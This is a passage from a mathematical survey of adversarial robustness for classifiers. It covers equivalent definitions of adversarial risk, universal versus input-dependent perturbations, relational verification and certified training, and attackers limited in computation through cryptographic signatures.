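For the 0-1 loss, Pydi and Jog prove that R_sup, R_F and R_Γ are equal (their Theorem 3). R_K lies between R_F and R_Γ, so it has the same value. The proof is for two labels and inputs from any complete and separable metric space, such as the space of real vectors. The set of inputs that the classifier labels 1 must be a Borel set, meaning one built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. A network that chooses the label by comparing continuous scores always meets this condition.

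The proof handles one label at a time. For label 0, let μ be the distribution of its inputs, and let A be the set of inputs that the classifier labels 1. The attacker wants to move inputs into A. Let A⊕ε be the set of inputs within distance ε of some member of A. The existential attacker succeeds exactly on A⊕ε, so the existential risk for this label is μ(A⊕ε). Lemma 5.1 in the paper proves that no distribution within W∞ distance ε of μ gives A a probability higher than μ(A⊕ε), and that a measurable map achieves this probability.

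The upper bound follows from the coupling. If the altered input is in A, the original input was within ε of A, and so was in A⊕ε. The probability that the altered input is in A is therefore at most the probability that the original input is in A⊕ε.

For the other direction, the proof uses a measurable selection theorem, which tells us when we can choose one point from each of many sets so that the choices form a measurable function. For any tolerance above 0, the theorem gives a measurable map that stays within the budget and whose loss at every x is within that tolerance of the best possible. Pydi and Jog set the tolerance to 1/2. Since every loss is 0 or 1, a loss within 1/2 of the best must equal it, so the map sends every point of A⊕ε into A.

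Repeating this for label 1 gives a second map, and together the two maps achieve the existential risk exactly. So for a classifier of this kind, an attacker who commits to one map for each label before seeing any inputs does as well as one who runs a new search for each input.

### When the risk has no value

The argument assumed that μ(A⊕ε) exists. A probability distribution on real vectors is usually defined only on Borel sets, and A⊕ε may not be Borel even if A is. Lemma 4.1 in the paper proves this for every ε above 0 with a three-dimensional example.

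Some Borel set S inside a flat square with sides of length 2ε has a projection onto one axis that is not a Borel set. Bending the square into half a cylinder of radius ε around that axis turns S into a set A. Every point of A is exactly ε from the axis, and only one point of the axis is that close to it, the one directly opposite. A point on the axis therefore belongs to A⊕ε exactly when it belongs to the projection of S. If A⊕ε were a Borel set, the projection would be one too, so A⊕ε is not a Borel set.

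A classifier that outputs 1 on A has a Borel decision region, but its existential risk is undefined if we allow only Borel sets. We can define the risk by extending each probability distribution to subsets of sets with probability 0. A⊕ε is always universally measurable, meaning that every distribution extended this way assigns it a value. Theorem 3 uses this extension.

*On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) contains the same result about A⊕ε, with a footnote correcting the original version, which wrongly claimed the result for every universally measurable A in any metric space. Pydi and Jog say that ignoring these issues may do no harm in applied work but has led to incorrect proofs in theoretical papers. No network that runs on a computer will have the bent set as its decision region.

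Some authors avoid the problem by counting every input whose distance to A is at most ε. These inputs always form a closed set, so the risk is well defined. It can be too large, however, because an input can be at distance ε from A without any member of A being within ε of it. On the number line from the first section, with the budget cut to 0.5, the attacker can move −0.5 only as far as 0, where h still answers correctly. The closed version still counts −0.5 as successfully attacked and gives a risk of 1, although the existential risk is 1/2.

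For real vectors, Pydi and Jog extend part of Theorem 3 to Lebesgue measurable decision regions, a class that includes all Borel sets and all subsets of sets with zero volume. In their Theorem 5, they prove that R_sup equals R_Γ and that some distribution in the W∞ ball achieves this value. Their proof uses a different technique and does not give a map that produces the distribution, so the theorem does not cover R_F.

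They do list R_F as equal to the rest when the inputs of each label have a density, so that sets of zero volume have probability 0. In that case we can write down a map without a selection theorem:

1. Choose a countable list of points in A that comes arbitrarily close to every point of A.
2. Send each x to the first point on the list that is less than ε away.
3. If there is no such point, leave x alone.

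This map is measurable because it moves inputs to only countably many points, and the set of inputs moved to each point is Borel. The map can miss only inputs whose distance to A is exactly ε, and Pydi and Jog prove that the set of such inputs has zero volume.

### When no perturbation is best

When the loss can take more than two values, there may also be no input that attains its supremum. Suppose the allowed inputs are the interval [0, 1], whatever x is, and the loss of x' is x' itself when x' is below 1, and 0 when x' equals 1. The supremum of the loss is 1, but no x' reaches it. Choosing 0.99 gives a loss of 0.99, choosing 0.999 gives 0.999, and any choice below 1 can be improved in the same way.

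Every map here has an average loss below 1. The map that always chooses 1 − 1/n has an average loss of 1 − 1/n, which gets as close to 1 as we like as n grows, so there is no best map. R_F is a supremum, so it still equals 1 and agrees with R_sup, even though no attacker achieves this value.

Theorem 4 of Pydi and Jog covers general losses and any finite number of labels. If the loss is upper semianalytic, a technical condition that every Borel measurable loss meets, then R_sup equals R_Γ. If the loss is also upper semicontinuous, then all four quantities are equal. An upper semicontinuous function can jump up at a point but not drop there. The loss in the example drops from nearly 1 to 0 at x' = 1, so it is not upper semicontinuous.

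Their proof shows more than the theorem states. Before using upper semicontinuity, it builds, for any tolerance, a measurable map whose loss is within that tolerance of the supremum at every x. For a bounded loss, this makes all four quantities equal under the weaker condition. Upper semicontinuity is necessary only to find a map that reaches the supremum. That step also assumes that B(x, ε) is compact, which is true of closed balls of real vectors but not in infinite-dimensional spaces.

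This complication doesn't affect the existential risk, because a 0-1 loss with a supremum of 1 takes the value 1 somewhere. It also doesn't affect training a network with a continuous loss if the attacker can move real vectors by up to and including ε. It can arise if the attacker must move them by strictly less than ε, because the best perturbation may then lie on the excluded edge. There may also be no smallest harmful change. For instance, to fool h on −0.5, the attacker has to move the input by more than 0.5, and there is no smallest number greater than 0.5.

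Later theory builds on these results. *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022) describes optimal attacks as universally measurable maps, one for each label, that move each point by at most ε. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) still represents the attacker as a choice of distributions from W∞ balls, which suits theorems about equilibria between attacker and classifier.

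### Why random perturbations don't help

An attacker gains nothing by choosing perturbations at random. Suppose an input has two allowed substitutes, with losses of 0.2 and 0.7. Tossing a fair coin between them gives an average loss of 0.45, and any other mixture gives at most 0.7, which the attacker can get by always choosing the second. Because an average never exceeds the largest of the values averaged, the same holds at every input, so R_K cannot exceed R_sup. By the equivalence theorems, ordinary maps therefore do as well as kernels.

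Randomizing does not help even when no best substitute exists. In the example on [0, 1], every fixed choice has a loss below 1, so every random choice has an average loss below 1.

For a single known classifier whose losses the attacker can compare, a definition of risk that allows random perturbations is therefore no stricter than one that forbids them. An attacker who has to commit to an attack before learning which classifier is in use may do better by randomizing. Pydi and Jog introduced kernels in their 2019 paper partly because real attackers may randomize, and partly to avoid the measurability problems of the pointwise formula.

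### Training against an attack map

In adversarial training, the defender trains the classifier on altered examples in place of the original ones. The usual method searches for a harmful change to each example separately. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, treat the attack map itself as the thing to optimize. Their attacker has no fixed budget but pays for distance. If f(z) is the classifier's loss on an example z, the attacker looks for the map T with the largest average of

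f(T(z)) − λ‖T(z) − z‖²,

where a larger λ makes movement more expensive.

Finding the best T is equivalent to solving a separate problem for each example. For a finite training set, we can construct T by picking one solution for each example, as in the table of two-bit strings, so no measurable selection is needed. The paper also proves that a measurable best map exists on the whole input space. The proof assumes that the loss is Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. The squared penalty then outweighs any gain from a large enough move, so a best point always exists.

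Earlier work on neural attack maps relied on Brenier's theorem, which concerns turning one distribution into another with the smallest average squared distance moved. If the first distribution has a density, a map achieves this minimum, and the map is the gradient of a convex function. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) uses the theorem to write every distribution the attacker could choose as the result of a map. But a training set is a finite collection of points, so it has no density, and a map cannot split the probability at one point between two destinations. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they need a map only for the best attack.

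They prove that the best map is cyclically monotone, meaning that no reassignment of its outputs among its inputs reduces the total squared distance. Reassigning the outputs leaves the same altered examples, and hence the same losses. If it also reduced the distance, the new map would do the same damage with less total squared distance, so the original map would not have been the best.

Separate searches can violate this. In one of the paper's examples, two searches start at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) and climb to (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00). The total squared distance is about 36.6, but swapping the end points reduces it to about 28.0. Each search stopped where no small step helped, and the first had no access to the second's end point, which was much better for it.

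The paper offers two remedies. One is multi-start particle ascent, which tests, for each example in a batch, the end points reached from the other examples, moves to the best of them, and continues the ascent from there. If the examples come from a distribution with positive density everywhere, the attack becomes nearly optimal with high probability as the batch grows. However, this method gives a map only on the current batch. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (2025) objects to discrete worst-case distributions on similar grounds, because they contain only perturbed training points and do not generalize to new ones.

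The second remedy gives a map for all inputs. It trains an auxiliary network whose output is a convex function of its input, and uses the gradient of that function as T. This gradient is cyclically monotone whatever the network's weights are.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They tested the classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

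| Attack used in training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.12% | 0.20% | not reported |
| Separate searches, fixed budget | 90.05% | 50.26% | 659 |
| Separate searches, paying for distance | 90.08% | 48.86% | 1,320 |
| Neural map without the convexity constraint | 89.46% | 44.27% | 11,051 |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.39% | 54.47% | 3,612 |
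| Gradient of a convex network | 91.41% | 57.71% | 4,037 |

Writing the attack as a neural map does not help by itself, since the unconstrained map did worse than separate searches and took much longer to train. Adding the convexity constraint raised accuracy under attack by more than 13 points. The convex method also balanced a simulated pole longest in every variant of a control task, including those with heavier poles and stronger gravity than in training. But on two newer test sets of similar photographs, it was less accurate than the undefended classifier, by 4.6 and 3.0 points.

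The paper attributes the gains to less wasted distance. It measures this waste by the Monge gap, the average squared distance that a map moves the examples minus the smallest average that would produce the same altered set. A map falls short of the best attack by at least λ times its Monge gap. The two new methods had the smallest gaps and the best accuracy under attack, but the other methods do not follow this pattern. One based on random sampling had the largest gap and still reached 50.37% under AutoAttack, slightly more than either kind of separate search. A small gap also does not guarantee a strong attack, because a map that leaves every input unchanged has a gap of 0 and does no damage.

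The training and test attackers also have different constraints. The training attacker may move one photograph a long way if the gain outweighs the penalty, while the test attacker has the same hard limit for every photograph. The results therefore show that training against a better attack of the penalized kind improved resistance to one with a hard limit.

### What the existence of a map leaves open

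None of these theorems limits the size of T. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, and a table for T needs a row for each. A short rule may generate the whole table, as the one-line rule on the number line does, but the table's existence does not guarantee such a rule.

With infinitely many inputs, T may exist even though no program can compute it. Let each input be a pair of whole numbers (n, t), and let the attacker replace t with any other whole number but leave n unchanged. The classifier runs the nth computer program for t steps and outputs 1 if the program has stopped by then, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the correct label is always 0, so a harmful t exists exactly when the nth program eventually stops. We can define the best map by choosing the smallest harmful t if there is one, and 0 if there is none.

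Anyone who could compute this map could also find out whether the nth program ever stops, by running that program for the number of steps the map returns. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this question for every n, so no program computes the map. An attacker can still try t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and will find a harmful value whenever one exists, but cannot always tell when none exists.

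Even a computable map may be unknown. The selection theorem behind Theorem 3 proves that a suitable map exists but gives no practical way to find it. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues face the same problem in training. The best map exists, but their algorithms only approximate it because the search problem for each example has many local maxima.

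## Deciding whether one perturbation must work on every input

To compare the fixed-perturbation attacker, who adds one vector δ to every input, with the existential attacker, let e(δ, x, y) be 1 if h(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 otherwise, and let E denote the average over inputs and labels. The fixed-perturbation risk is

R_fix = max over δ of E[e(δ, x, y)],

where δ ranges over the perturbations within the budget. In the same notation, the existential risk is

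R_adv = E[max over δ of e(δ, x, y)].

R_fix never exceeds R_adv. For any δ, e(δ, x, y) is at most the largest value that any perturbation achieves at that input, so averaging over inputs gives E[e(δ, x, y)] ≤ R_adv. This includes the δ that maximizes the average, which gives R_fix. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, state the inequality for a general loss and add that the ordinary risk is at most R_fix, because the attacker may choose δ = 0.

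Suppose there are four equally likely inputs, and the classifier gets all of them right when they are unaltered. The attacker can add δ₁, add δ₂ or do nothing.

| Input | With δ₁ | With δ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right |
| B | wrong | right |
| C | right | wrong |
| D | right | right |

The best fixed perturbation is δ₁, which fools the classifier on two of the four inputs, so R_fix is 1/2. An input-dependent attacker uses δ₁ on A and B and δ₂ on C, so R_adv is 3/4.

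### When the attacker has to commit first

A fixed perturbation is a realistic model when the attacker must act before the input exists. Mummadi and colleagues give the example of a semi-transparent sticker on a camera, which adds roughly the same pattern to every picture. They also cite a universal perturbation that hides nearby pedestrians from a network that labels each pixel of a street scene. Such a perturbation might deceive an emergency braking system. Playing a prepared sound near a voice assistant is a similar case. Fixed perturbations can also arise without an attacker. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, mention faulty input devices that distort every image in the same way.

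An attacker who edits a known file before uploading it has the input and can spend hours on it, so the input-dependent model applies. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh) cites studies of cameras and audio as evidence that input-specific attacks are impractical. That is plausible for a camera on a moving car, but it doesn't apply to spam, malware or pirated video.

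Some attackers fall in between, such as one who prepares ten stickers and picks the most suitable after seeing the scene. Each sticker fools the classifier on at most a fraction R_fix of inputs, the fixed-perturbation risk, so the ten together succeed on at most 10 × R_fix. If R_fix is 1%, this attacker succeeds on at most 10% of inputs, which is a useful guarantee, but if R_fix is 10%, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing.

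### From the first demonstration to current defences

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to show that a single small perturbation can fool an image classifier on most natural images. Its algorithm starts with δ = 0 and goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current δ fails to change the classifier's label for an image, the algorithm finds the smallest extra perturbation that would change it and adds it to δ. If δ then exceeds the size limit, the algorithm shrinks it back. It makes several passes over the images, until δ fools the classifier on enough of them.

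"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" reports tests of six networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 10, in images whose largest value was about 250 on average. For each network, a single perturbation computed from 10,000 training images changed the predicted label of between 77.8% and 93.7% of the 50,000 validation images. For one network, a perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, changed the label of more than 30% of the validation images. The perturbations also transferred between networks. The one computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five.

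These perturbations pushed most images towards a few dominant labels. With 1,000 labels, few images already have one of the dominant ones. This helps to explain why a fixed perturbation does so much better here than in the two-point example, where a shift could cause errors on only one of the two labels.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried to defend the most vulnerable network by continuing to train it on images to which they had added one of ten precomputed perturbations. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%. Mummadi and colleagues suspect that networks trained this way overfit to the precomputed perturbations. Computing a new universal perturbation at every training step would avoid this problem but require too much computation.

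Their own method divides each training batch into groups and computes one perturbation per group. Networks trained this way withstood perturbations about three times as large on image classification and five times as large on street scenes, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell by no more than 5%. Perturbations that still fooled the networks were clearly visible.

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, observed that a universal perturbation concentrates the activity of a network's deeper layers in a few units. They therefore altered ordinary images to produce the same concentration and trained the network to label the altered images correctly. This method needs at most 5% of the original training data and does not require computing any universal perturbations. Across seven networks, the average success rate of attacks designed to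 force a chosen label fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and average accuracy under attack rose from 12.6% to 69.3%. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell by about 2 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues also tested TRADES, a method that trains against input-dependent perturbations. It reached 81.6% accuracy under universal attack but lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 points. Training against the stronger attacker also helps against the weaker one, as expected from the inequality between the two risks. Whether the extra loss of ordinary accuracy is acceptable depends on whether the stronger attacker is a realistic threat.

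### Between one input and all of them

Several models lie between the two attackers. Mummadi and colleagues let s inputs share a perturbation. Groups of one give the input-dependent attacker, and merging groups cannot raise the risk, because the attacker must then use the same perturbation on more inputs. In the table of four inputs, the attacker can cause three errors with the groups {A, B} and {C, D}, but only two with a single group of four. The risk also depends on which inputs are grouped together. With {A, C} and {B, D}, the attacker can cause only one error in each group, for a total of two.

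*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* instead restricts the perturbations to those that are k-common, meaning that they fool the classifier on at least k inputs in the data. In the table, δ₁ is 2-common and δ₂ is only 1-common. If the attacker may choose separately for each input among the k-common perturbations, the risk is 3/4 for k = 1. For k = 2 it is 1/2, because only δ₁ is left.

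Raising k leaves fewer perturbations to choose from, so the risk cannot rise. It also cannot fall below R_fix while the best fixed perturbation is still an option, which is the case until k exceeds the number of inputs that perturbation fools. The paper proves this for general losses and so obtains a series of upper bounds on the fixed-perturbation loss, which tighten as k grows.

In k-input relational verification, the k inputs are given, whereas the definition of a k-common perturbation does not specify which k inputs it fools. The verifier tries to prove that no single perturbation can fool the classifier on all the given inputs, or to bound how many it can affect. It cannot rule out such a perturbation for A and B in the table, because δ₁ fools the classifier on both. No single perturbation works on both A and C, even though an attacker can fool the classifier on each separately.

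A verifier can also certify a large data set one group at a time. An attacker can use the best perturbation for the whole set in every group, so the groups' worst error counts add up to at least the worst count for the whole set. The resulting certificate holds against an attacker limited to one perturbation, and also against a stronger one who may change the perturbation between groups.

### How a verifier ties the runs together

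Checking inputs separately can miss a proof that exists. In the two-point example, call the distance by which an input is on the correct side of 0 its margin. After a shift by δ, the margins of 0.5 and −0.5 are

m₁ = 0.5 + δ and m₂ = 0.5 − δ.

With a budget of 0.6, each margin can fall to −0.1, so checking the inputs separately certifies neither. A joint check can do better because δ is the same for both. The two margins average 0.5 whatever δ is, so the larger is always at least 0.5, and at least one input is always classified correctly.

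Banerjee and Singh apply this reasoning to neural networks. The margin of input i is now the score of its correct label minus the highest score of any other label. This is a complicated function of δ, so the verifier replaces it with a linear lower bound aᵢ + Lᵢ·δ that holds throughout the budget. It then gives each input a weight λᵢ of at least 0, with the weights adding up to 1. If the attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε, the lowest possible value of the weighted average is

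Σ λᵢaᵢ − ε‖Σ λᵢLᵢ‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. If this is at least 0, no perturbation can fool the network on all the inputs.

The subtracted term shrinks when the vectors Lᵢ point in different directions and partly cancel, as the two shifts did on the line. Putting all the weight on one input gives the separate check for that input, so with the best weights the joint check is never worse than the separate ones.

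For a ReLU unit, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the output max(0, z), so a verifier can choose the slope α of its linear lower bound. A single-input verifier picks the best slopes for one input. Banerjee and Singh use gradient steps to choose the slopes for all the inputs together with the weights, so that the bounds suit the joint question.

In the last step, an integer program finds the smallest number of inputs that can remain correctly classified, given everything the verifier has proved about individual inputs and groups. Suppose the verifier cannot certify any of ten inputs separately, but proves that no single perturbation works on two of them. Then each perturbation can make at most one input fail, so the certified accuracy is 90%.

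Banerjee and Singh compared this with checking each input separately and with an earlier method that computes the linear bounds separately and only then requires δ to be the same. They used sets of 20 MNIST digits and 10 CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives certified accuracy against a fixed perturbation for three of their 14 cases.

| Network and budget | Separate checks | Same δ, separate bounds | Same δ, joint bounds |
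|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, robust training, 0.15 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10, robust training, 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 1/255 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% |

Part of this advantage comes from comparing against a weak single-input verifier. Stronger ones use branch and bound, which splits the problem according to whether the input z of a ReLU unit is positive or negative. The unit is exactly linear in each case, so bounding it adds no error. Suresh and colleagues combined this splitting with joint bounds and tested the combination on sets of 50 inputs. On one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 2/255, the method of Banerjee and Singh certified 78.8%, the best single-input verifiers certified 79.6%, and the combination certified 83.6%. Across nine networks, the combination beat the best earlier verifier by 0.6 to 4.8 percentage points.

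A higher certified figure for the fixed-perturbation attacker can therefore reflect either a weaker attacker or a better verifier. To tell which, we need to compare the attackers using verifiers of similar strength. All these figures are lower bounds, because the verifiers can fail to prove true claims. None of the methods scales to networks trained on ImageNet.

In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still describe relational verification as "much underexplored". Their method splits on the difference between a unit's values in two runs, rather than on its value in either run. This could suit universal perturbations, since x₁ + δ and x₂ + δ always differ by x₁ − x₂. However, their 817 test problems concern global robustness.

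### What a network gains by facing only the weaker attacker

Certified training adjusts a network so that a verifier can prove more about it, but usually lowers its ordinary accuracy. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* introduces CITRUS, the first such method designed for fixed perturbations. CITRUS builds on SABR, a method for input-dependent attackers. SABR finds a harmful perturbation for each training image, draws a small box around the perturbed image, and trains the network to classify the whole box correctly.

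CITRUS also finds a harmful perturbation for each image in a batch of five, but trains the network on each image using only the perturbations found for the other four. If a perturbation fools the network on both an image and another in the batch (a 2-common perturbation), it is one of the other image's harmful perturbations, so training against the other images' perturbations is meant to cover it. A perturbation that works on only one image is no use to a fixed-perturbation attacker, so the network need not sacrifice accuracy to resist it.

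The results below give ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy against a single perturbation applied to every input. TAPS is another method for defending against attackers who choose a perturbation for each input. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Data and budget | Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TAPS | 79.76% | 66.62% |
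| | CITRUS | 83.45% | 66.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.38% | 41.57% |
| | TAPS | 52.82% | 40.90% |
| | CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |
| | CITRUS with each image's own perturbation added | 50.24% | 40.06% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | TAPS | 28.98% | 24.71% |
| | CITRUS | 35.62% | 26.27% |

The biggest gain in ordinary accuracy is 10.3 points, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At that budget, CITRUS has slightly lower certified accuracy than SABR and TAPS, even against the attacker it was designed for. The benefit of the weaker assumption is clearest from the variant that adds each image's own perturbation, which lowers ordinary accuracy by almost 13 points and raises certified accuracy by only 0.18 points.

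The verifier worked on five images at a time, so the certified figures also hold against an attacker who changes the perturbation every five images. Two methods of adversarial training against universal perturbations kept ordinary accuracy above 94% at 8/255, but the verifier could certify at most 1.51%. There is therefore almost no proof that those networks resist attack, though the result doesn't show that attackers can defeat them.

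The paper does not measure how much protection against input-dependent attackers CITRUS gives up, but it warns of a "false sense of security" where such attacks are feasible. Suresh and colleagues provide some evidence from running single-input verifiers on small networks trained with CITRUS and SABR. For perturbations of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the best of these verifiers certified 79.6% of the inputs that the CITRUS network classified correctly, compared with 80.0% for SABR. On MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.15, CITRUS did better, at 73.0% compared with 60.2%.

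So training against other images' perturbations can also protect against input-dependent attackers. But neither comparison covers CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where CITRUS improved ordinary accuracy the most and where we would most expect it to have reduced protection.

### Which guarantee implies the other

Since R_fix never exceeds R_adv, a guarantee against input-dependent attackers also covers fixed perturbations with the same budget. A guarantee against fixed perturbations does not cover input-dependent attackers, and R_adv can be any number of times larger than R_fix. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, far apart, and the classifier errs at exactly one point within the budget of each. If each of these points lies in a different direction from its input, any fixed perturbation fools the classifier on at most one input, so R_fix is 0.1% while R_adv is 100%.

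A certificate against input-dependent attackers shows which inputs are safe, while a fixed-perturbation certificate may only limit how many can fail at once. In the table of four inputs, any single perturbation leaves at least two classified correctly, but only D is safe from every perturbation. Someone who relies on the classifier's answer for A is still exposed to an attack on A, even though any perturbation that causes that error leaves C correct.

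A successful universal attack also shows that a model is vulnerable to input-dependent attacks. Sun and colleagues measure 69.3% accuracy under universal attack, so accuracy against the best input-dependent attacker with the same budget is at most 69.3% and may be far lower. Quoting such a figure as protection against input-dependent attacks therefore presents an upper limit on robust accuracy as a guarantee.

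## Limiting how much the attacker can compute

The existential attacker finds a harmful perturbation however long the search takes. A common objection is that a perturbation nobody can find does no harm, and cryptography partly supports this objection. Any method that encrypts a long message with a much shorter key is insecure against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but banks use such methods because trying every 128-bit key would take too long to be practical. Garg and colleagues ask whether classifiers could be protected in the same way, so that harmful perturbations exist but are infeasible to find.

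One argument against limiting the attacker is that a guarantee against all perturbations needs no assumption about what the attacker can compute. A guarantee against only efficient attackers assumes that some computational problem is hard, and someone may later find an efficient algorithm for it. The weaker guarantee is worth having only if limiting the attacker's computation lowers the risk by a useful amount.

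### A game with a limit on computation

Cryptographers usually define security through a game between an attacker and a challenger who follows fixed rules. Garg and colleagues define one for a classifier whose attacker may change up to b bits of an input:

1. The challenger draws labelled examples and trains a classifier h on them.
2. The challenger draws a new example (x, y) and sends it to the attacker.
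3. The attacker, who can run h on any input and draw more examples from the same distribution, returns an input x'.

The classifier may output a special symbol ⋆ instead of a label to flag suspected tampering. An attacker who changes x wins if x' differs from x in at most b bits and h(x') is neither y nor ⋆. An attacker who returns x unchanged wins whenever h(x) is not y, even if h(x) is ⋆. This exception makes false alarms on unchanged inputs count as errors. Without it, the risk under attack could be lower than the ordinary risk.

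The computational risk of h against attackers of size s is

R_s(h) = max over circuits A of size at most s of P[A wins],

where the size of a circuit is its number of gates, some of which may run h or draw an example. If s is unlimited and h never outputs ⋆, this is the existential risk, because a large enough circuit can contain the whole attack map.

Garg and colleagues say that h has computational risk at most R if, for every polynomial s(n), R_s(n)(h) exceeds R by at most a negligible amount. Here n is a parameter that grows with the length of the input. A quantity is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/nᵏ for every k, so 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not.

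When training and sampling are both efficient, anyone who claims to have broken such a guarantee can prove it by playing the game and winning noticeably more often than R. Defenders have no similar test to show that the guarantee holds, because the failure of many attackers does not show that the next one will fail.

### Three tools from cryptography

A one-way function f is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Given f(z) for a random string z, every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding a string that f maps to the same value. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate, because nobody has published an efficient way to recover the primes on an ordinary computer. One-way functions are only assumed to exist, but much of cryptography would be impossible without them.

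A digital signature scheme generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. The owner of the signing key can compute a signature σ for any message, and anyone with the verification key can check whether σ is valid for that message. In the one-time version that Garg and colleagues use, the attacker knows the verification key and sees the signature of one message of their choice. The scheme is secure if an efficient attacker has a negligible chance of producing a valid signature for a different message. An attacker with unlimited time can always forge one by trying every possible signature until one passes the check.

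An error-correcting code turns a message into a longer string, from which a decoder can recover the message even after some of the bits have changed. The code's rate is the length of the message divided by the length of the string, and its error rate is the largest fraction of the string's bits that can change with the decoder still always recovering the message. Repeating each bit five times is a poor code, because three changes to the same group of five corrupt a bit of the message, however long the message is. Better codes can correct changes to a constant fraction of the string, such as 5%, wherever the attacker makes them.

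### Signing every input

The construction starts with any classification task and any classifier h for it. Suppose that h has an ordinary risk of 1%, and that its existential risk is 60% against an attacker who can flip b bits. To draw an input for the new task:

1. Draw an example (x, y) from the original task.
2. Generate a new signing key and a new verification key vk.
3. Sign x to get σ.
4. Encode vk as a string [vk] of n bits, using an error-correcting code.
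5. Output (x, σ, [vk]) with label y.

The new classifier decodes vk and checks the signature. If σ is valid for x, the classifier outputs h(x), and otherwise it outputs ⋆.

Each input uses a new pair of keys. If all inputs shared one pair, somebody would have to give the verification key to the learner, who normally receives only examples, and nobody without the signing key could generate new examples. With new keys for each input, the attacker could try to replace vk with their own key and sign whatever they like. The code prevents this, because the attacker has to change a constant fraction of the n bits before [vk] decodes to a different key.

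An efficient attacker who can't change that many bits cannot produce a new error by changing σ or a few bits of [vk], since the classifier still outputs either h(x) or ⋆. To change x to a harmful x', the attacker needs a valid signature for x' under the original key and has only a negligible chance of finding one. The attacker therefore wins only when h was already wrong about x, so the computational risk is at most 1% plus a negligible amount.

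An attacker with unlimited computing power flips b bits to turn x into a harmful x', tries every possible signature until one is valid for x', and writes it over σ. This succeeds on at least 60% of inputs, and the total number of changes is at most b plus the length of the signature.

In Theorem 8 of Garg and colleagues (Theorem 6 in the published version), efficient attackers gain nothing even with a budget proportional to n, while unlimited attackers need only a polylogarithmic budget (one bounded by a power of log n). To get signatures this short, the proof assumes one-way functions that take exponential time to reverse. Suppose, with made-up sizes, that [vk] has 100,000 bits, the code corrects 5% of them, a signature has 500 bits and b is 10. Efficient attackers then fail with 5,000 changes, while an unlimited attacker succeeds with 510.

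The original task can also be one for which no efficient learner finds a classifier that resists unlimited attackers. Such tasks exist if one-way functions exist. The signed task still has this property, but it also has a classifier that resists efficient attackers.

This protection depends on two choices from earlier in the report. First, the attacker must stay close to a given input. Otherwise, since anyone can generate keys, the attacker could sign a harmful x' with their own key, and the classifier would accept it. Second, ⋆ must not count as a success for the attacker. Flipping one bit of x invalidates the signature, so an attacker who only wants to stop the classifier from answering needs very little computation.

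### A classifier that must always answer

A self-driving car has to decide how to act even when a traffic sign looks suspicious. For such cases, Garg and colleagues build a task in which the classifier always outputs 0 or 1. Each input contains an encoded string x, an encoded verification key, and n copies of a short string σ. σ is a valid signature of x if the label is 1, and a random string that is not a valid signature if the label is 0. The two labels are equally likely. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one of the n copies is valid.

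To change the answer from 1 to 0, an attacker must spoil all n copies, which takes at least n changes and exceeds the budget. Changing it from 0 to 1 takes only one valid signature, but an efficient attacker cannot find one, so the computational risk is negligible. An unlimited attacker finds a valid signature by exhaustive search and writes it over one copy. This turns every 0 into a 1, so the existential risk is 1/2.

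The label in this construction is whether the signature is valid, whatever the content of x. Unlike the construction with ⋆, this one does not extend an existing task.

*Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022) gives another task without ⋆, in which a robust classifier needs fewer parameters if the attacker's computation is limited. The label is a random bit. Each input contains this bit and a signature on it, encoded so that a decoder given a damaged string can list every bit and signature whose encoding is close to that string. Against an efficient attacker, the classifier needs only a constant number of parameters to pick the entry with a valid signature. An unlimited attacker can forge a signature for the opposite bit, so the classifier must recover the label from a second, masked copy of the bit. To remove the mask, it must store a long string,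 whose length can be any polynomial in the security parameter.

### Why the gap requires hard problems

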